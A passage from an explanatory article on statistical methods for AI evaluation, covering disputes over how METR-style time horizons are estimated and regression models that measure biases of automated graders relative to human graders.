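The separate slopes could also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improved. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

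#### Adding differences between tasks of the same length

METR's equation assigns the same success probability to every task of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the tasks to differ. In their full version, the difficulty of a task is

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect,

where f is a curve estimated from the data and both effects are random. A beta-binomial distribution allows for agreement between runs. It was needed because all the runs agreed for 83% of the pairings of AI model and task, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

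The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people 30 minutes were not much harder for AI models than tasks that took 2 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new 50% horizons differed substantially from METR's for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The fitted curves barely changed for the strongest AI models.

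Nguyen and Fithian also tested the predictions on task families left out of the fit. The full version scored better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures, but so did a simpler version with the same kind of curve and no random effects. The improvement therefore probably came mainly from letting the curve bend. For most individual AI models, the difference in scores was too uncertain to show which version was better.

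Their ability estimates, rescaled to the same units, almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. METR's figures therefore work well for ranking AI models, even where they give the wrong task length.

#### The dispute about 80% horizons

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item response model that also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss estimated that horizons double every 4.3 months (credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate of about 4 months.

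The 80% horizon was less certain, because it can refer either to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The two definitions agree at 50% but not at 80%, for the same reason that typical-task success and average success differ. For example, an AI model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 passes a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time. If the difficulty of tasks of the same length has a standard deviation of 3 logits, the model's 80% horizon for random tasks is only about 15 minutes.

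Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too high. METR staff replied that their curve is fitted to every task at each length, so it already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. For the newest AI model in the data, Moss's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's was 42 minutes.

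Barry had built another Bayesian version that also used random task effects, with an older release of the data. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's figure was about an eighth of METR's. Barry suspected the gap came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. Moss included those tasks, so errors in the estimated times counted as differences in difficulty. Barry calculated the horizons only from tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

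Two hierarchical models that estimate the same quantity therefore moved the estimate in opposite directions. Neither is a good reason to replace METR's 80% figure with a precise new one until researchers can separate errors in the human times from real differences in difficulty.

#### Uncertain human times and the choice of tasks

The human times are hard to measure. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though Barry considers this figure very uncertain.

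ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much more robust than any single horizon, unless the errors in human times change systematically as tasks get longer.

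The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of statistical model. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. METR's bootstrap already accounts for this uncertainty, because some of its redrawn samples leave those tasks out.

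### Automated graders

An automated grader, or autograder, is a language model that scores the answers of other AI models. It is much cheaper than a human grader but may be stricter, or give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from its own model family. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents regressions, developed at AISI, that estimate these biases while comparing the graded models. The software is part of HiBayES.

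For scores from 1 to 10, they use an ordered logistic model. It assumes that each answer has an underlying quality rating φ, and that fixed cutpoints divide the range of ratings into the ten scores. The equations are

logit(probability of a score of j or lower) = cⱼ − φ,

φ = overall level + grader effect + AI model effect,

where cⱼ is the cutpoint between scores j and j + 1. Suppose a grader gives half of all answers a score of 5 or lower. A grader who is stricter by 1 logit would give 73% of the same answers a score of 5 or lower. The cutpoints do not have to be evenly spaced, so moving from 3 to 4 can require a different improvement from moving from 9 to 10.

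The analyst adds an interaction between grader and AI model to look for favouritism. An effect for each question can show which questions get low scores from all graders.

#### What an average over graders can hide

Suppose human graders always give 2 points more than an autograder, and two AI models produce equally good answers. If humans grade 80% of the first model's answers and 20% of the second's, the first model's average score will be 1.2 points higher. Including a grader effect in the regression removes this artificial gap. If every grader scores every answer, differences in strictness affect both models equally, so simple averages give a fair comparison.

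Favouritism can remain hidden even when every grader scores every answer. Suppose two autograders each add 1 point to answers from their own family. Averaging their scores adds half a point to each family, so the comparison between those two is fair. But a model from a third family gets no bonus, so it appears half a point worse relative to them than it is.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated scores. In one example, two AI models answer each of four questions 25 times, and all the graders score every answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, is below zero. An evaluator who saw only this figure might conclude that the graders' judgements were useless.

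The regression shows that the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the autograders. The interactions between graders and questions are close to zero, so the graders showed little sign of disagreeing about particular questions. The researchers then subtracted each grader's estimated strictness from φ, simulated new scores and calculated alpha again. Agreement was substantially higher, so most of the disagreement had come from constant differences in strictness, which an evaluator could correct for. Reducing random disagreement would require better instructions or more graders.

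This result did not require partial pooling, because the regression estimated each grader's effect without a shared distribution. The examples also use simulated data with biases that the researchers built in, so they show that the method can find such biases, but not how common they are among real graders. Messing's AILuminate results, from real AI graders, are better evidence that the problem matters.

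#### Pooling the graders

Dubois and colleagues use a hierarchical version when there are several human graders and several autograders. Each grader's effect comes from a distribution for its type:

grader effect ~ Normal(μ_type, σ²_type),

where the type is human or automated. The difference between the two values of μ estimates how autograders in general differ from human graders in general. Pooling also steadies the estimate for a grader who has scored only a few answers.

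The example has only three graders of each type, so the estimates of σ are very uncertain. Even if σ were known to be 0.5 logits for both types, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be at least 0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.41 logits. The 95% interval would therefore extend at least about 0.8 logits on each side, however many answers the six graders scored.

An evaluator who will always use the same autograder can simply have it and a person score the same 100 answers, then average the differences, since the result doesn't need to apply to other autograders. The regression is more useful when graders have scored different answers, or when the evaluator also wants to test for favouritism or a preference for long answers.

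Both methods measure bias relative to the human scores, which Dubois and colleagues treat as a form of ground truth. If the human graders are too lenient, an accurate autograder will look too strict. To test whether they are, an evaluator needs answers whose quality is known in some other way, such as answers with deliberately inserted errors.
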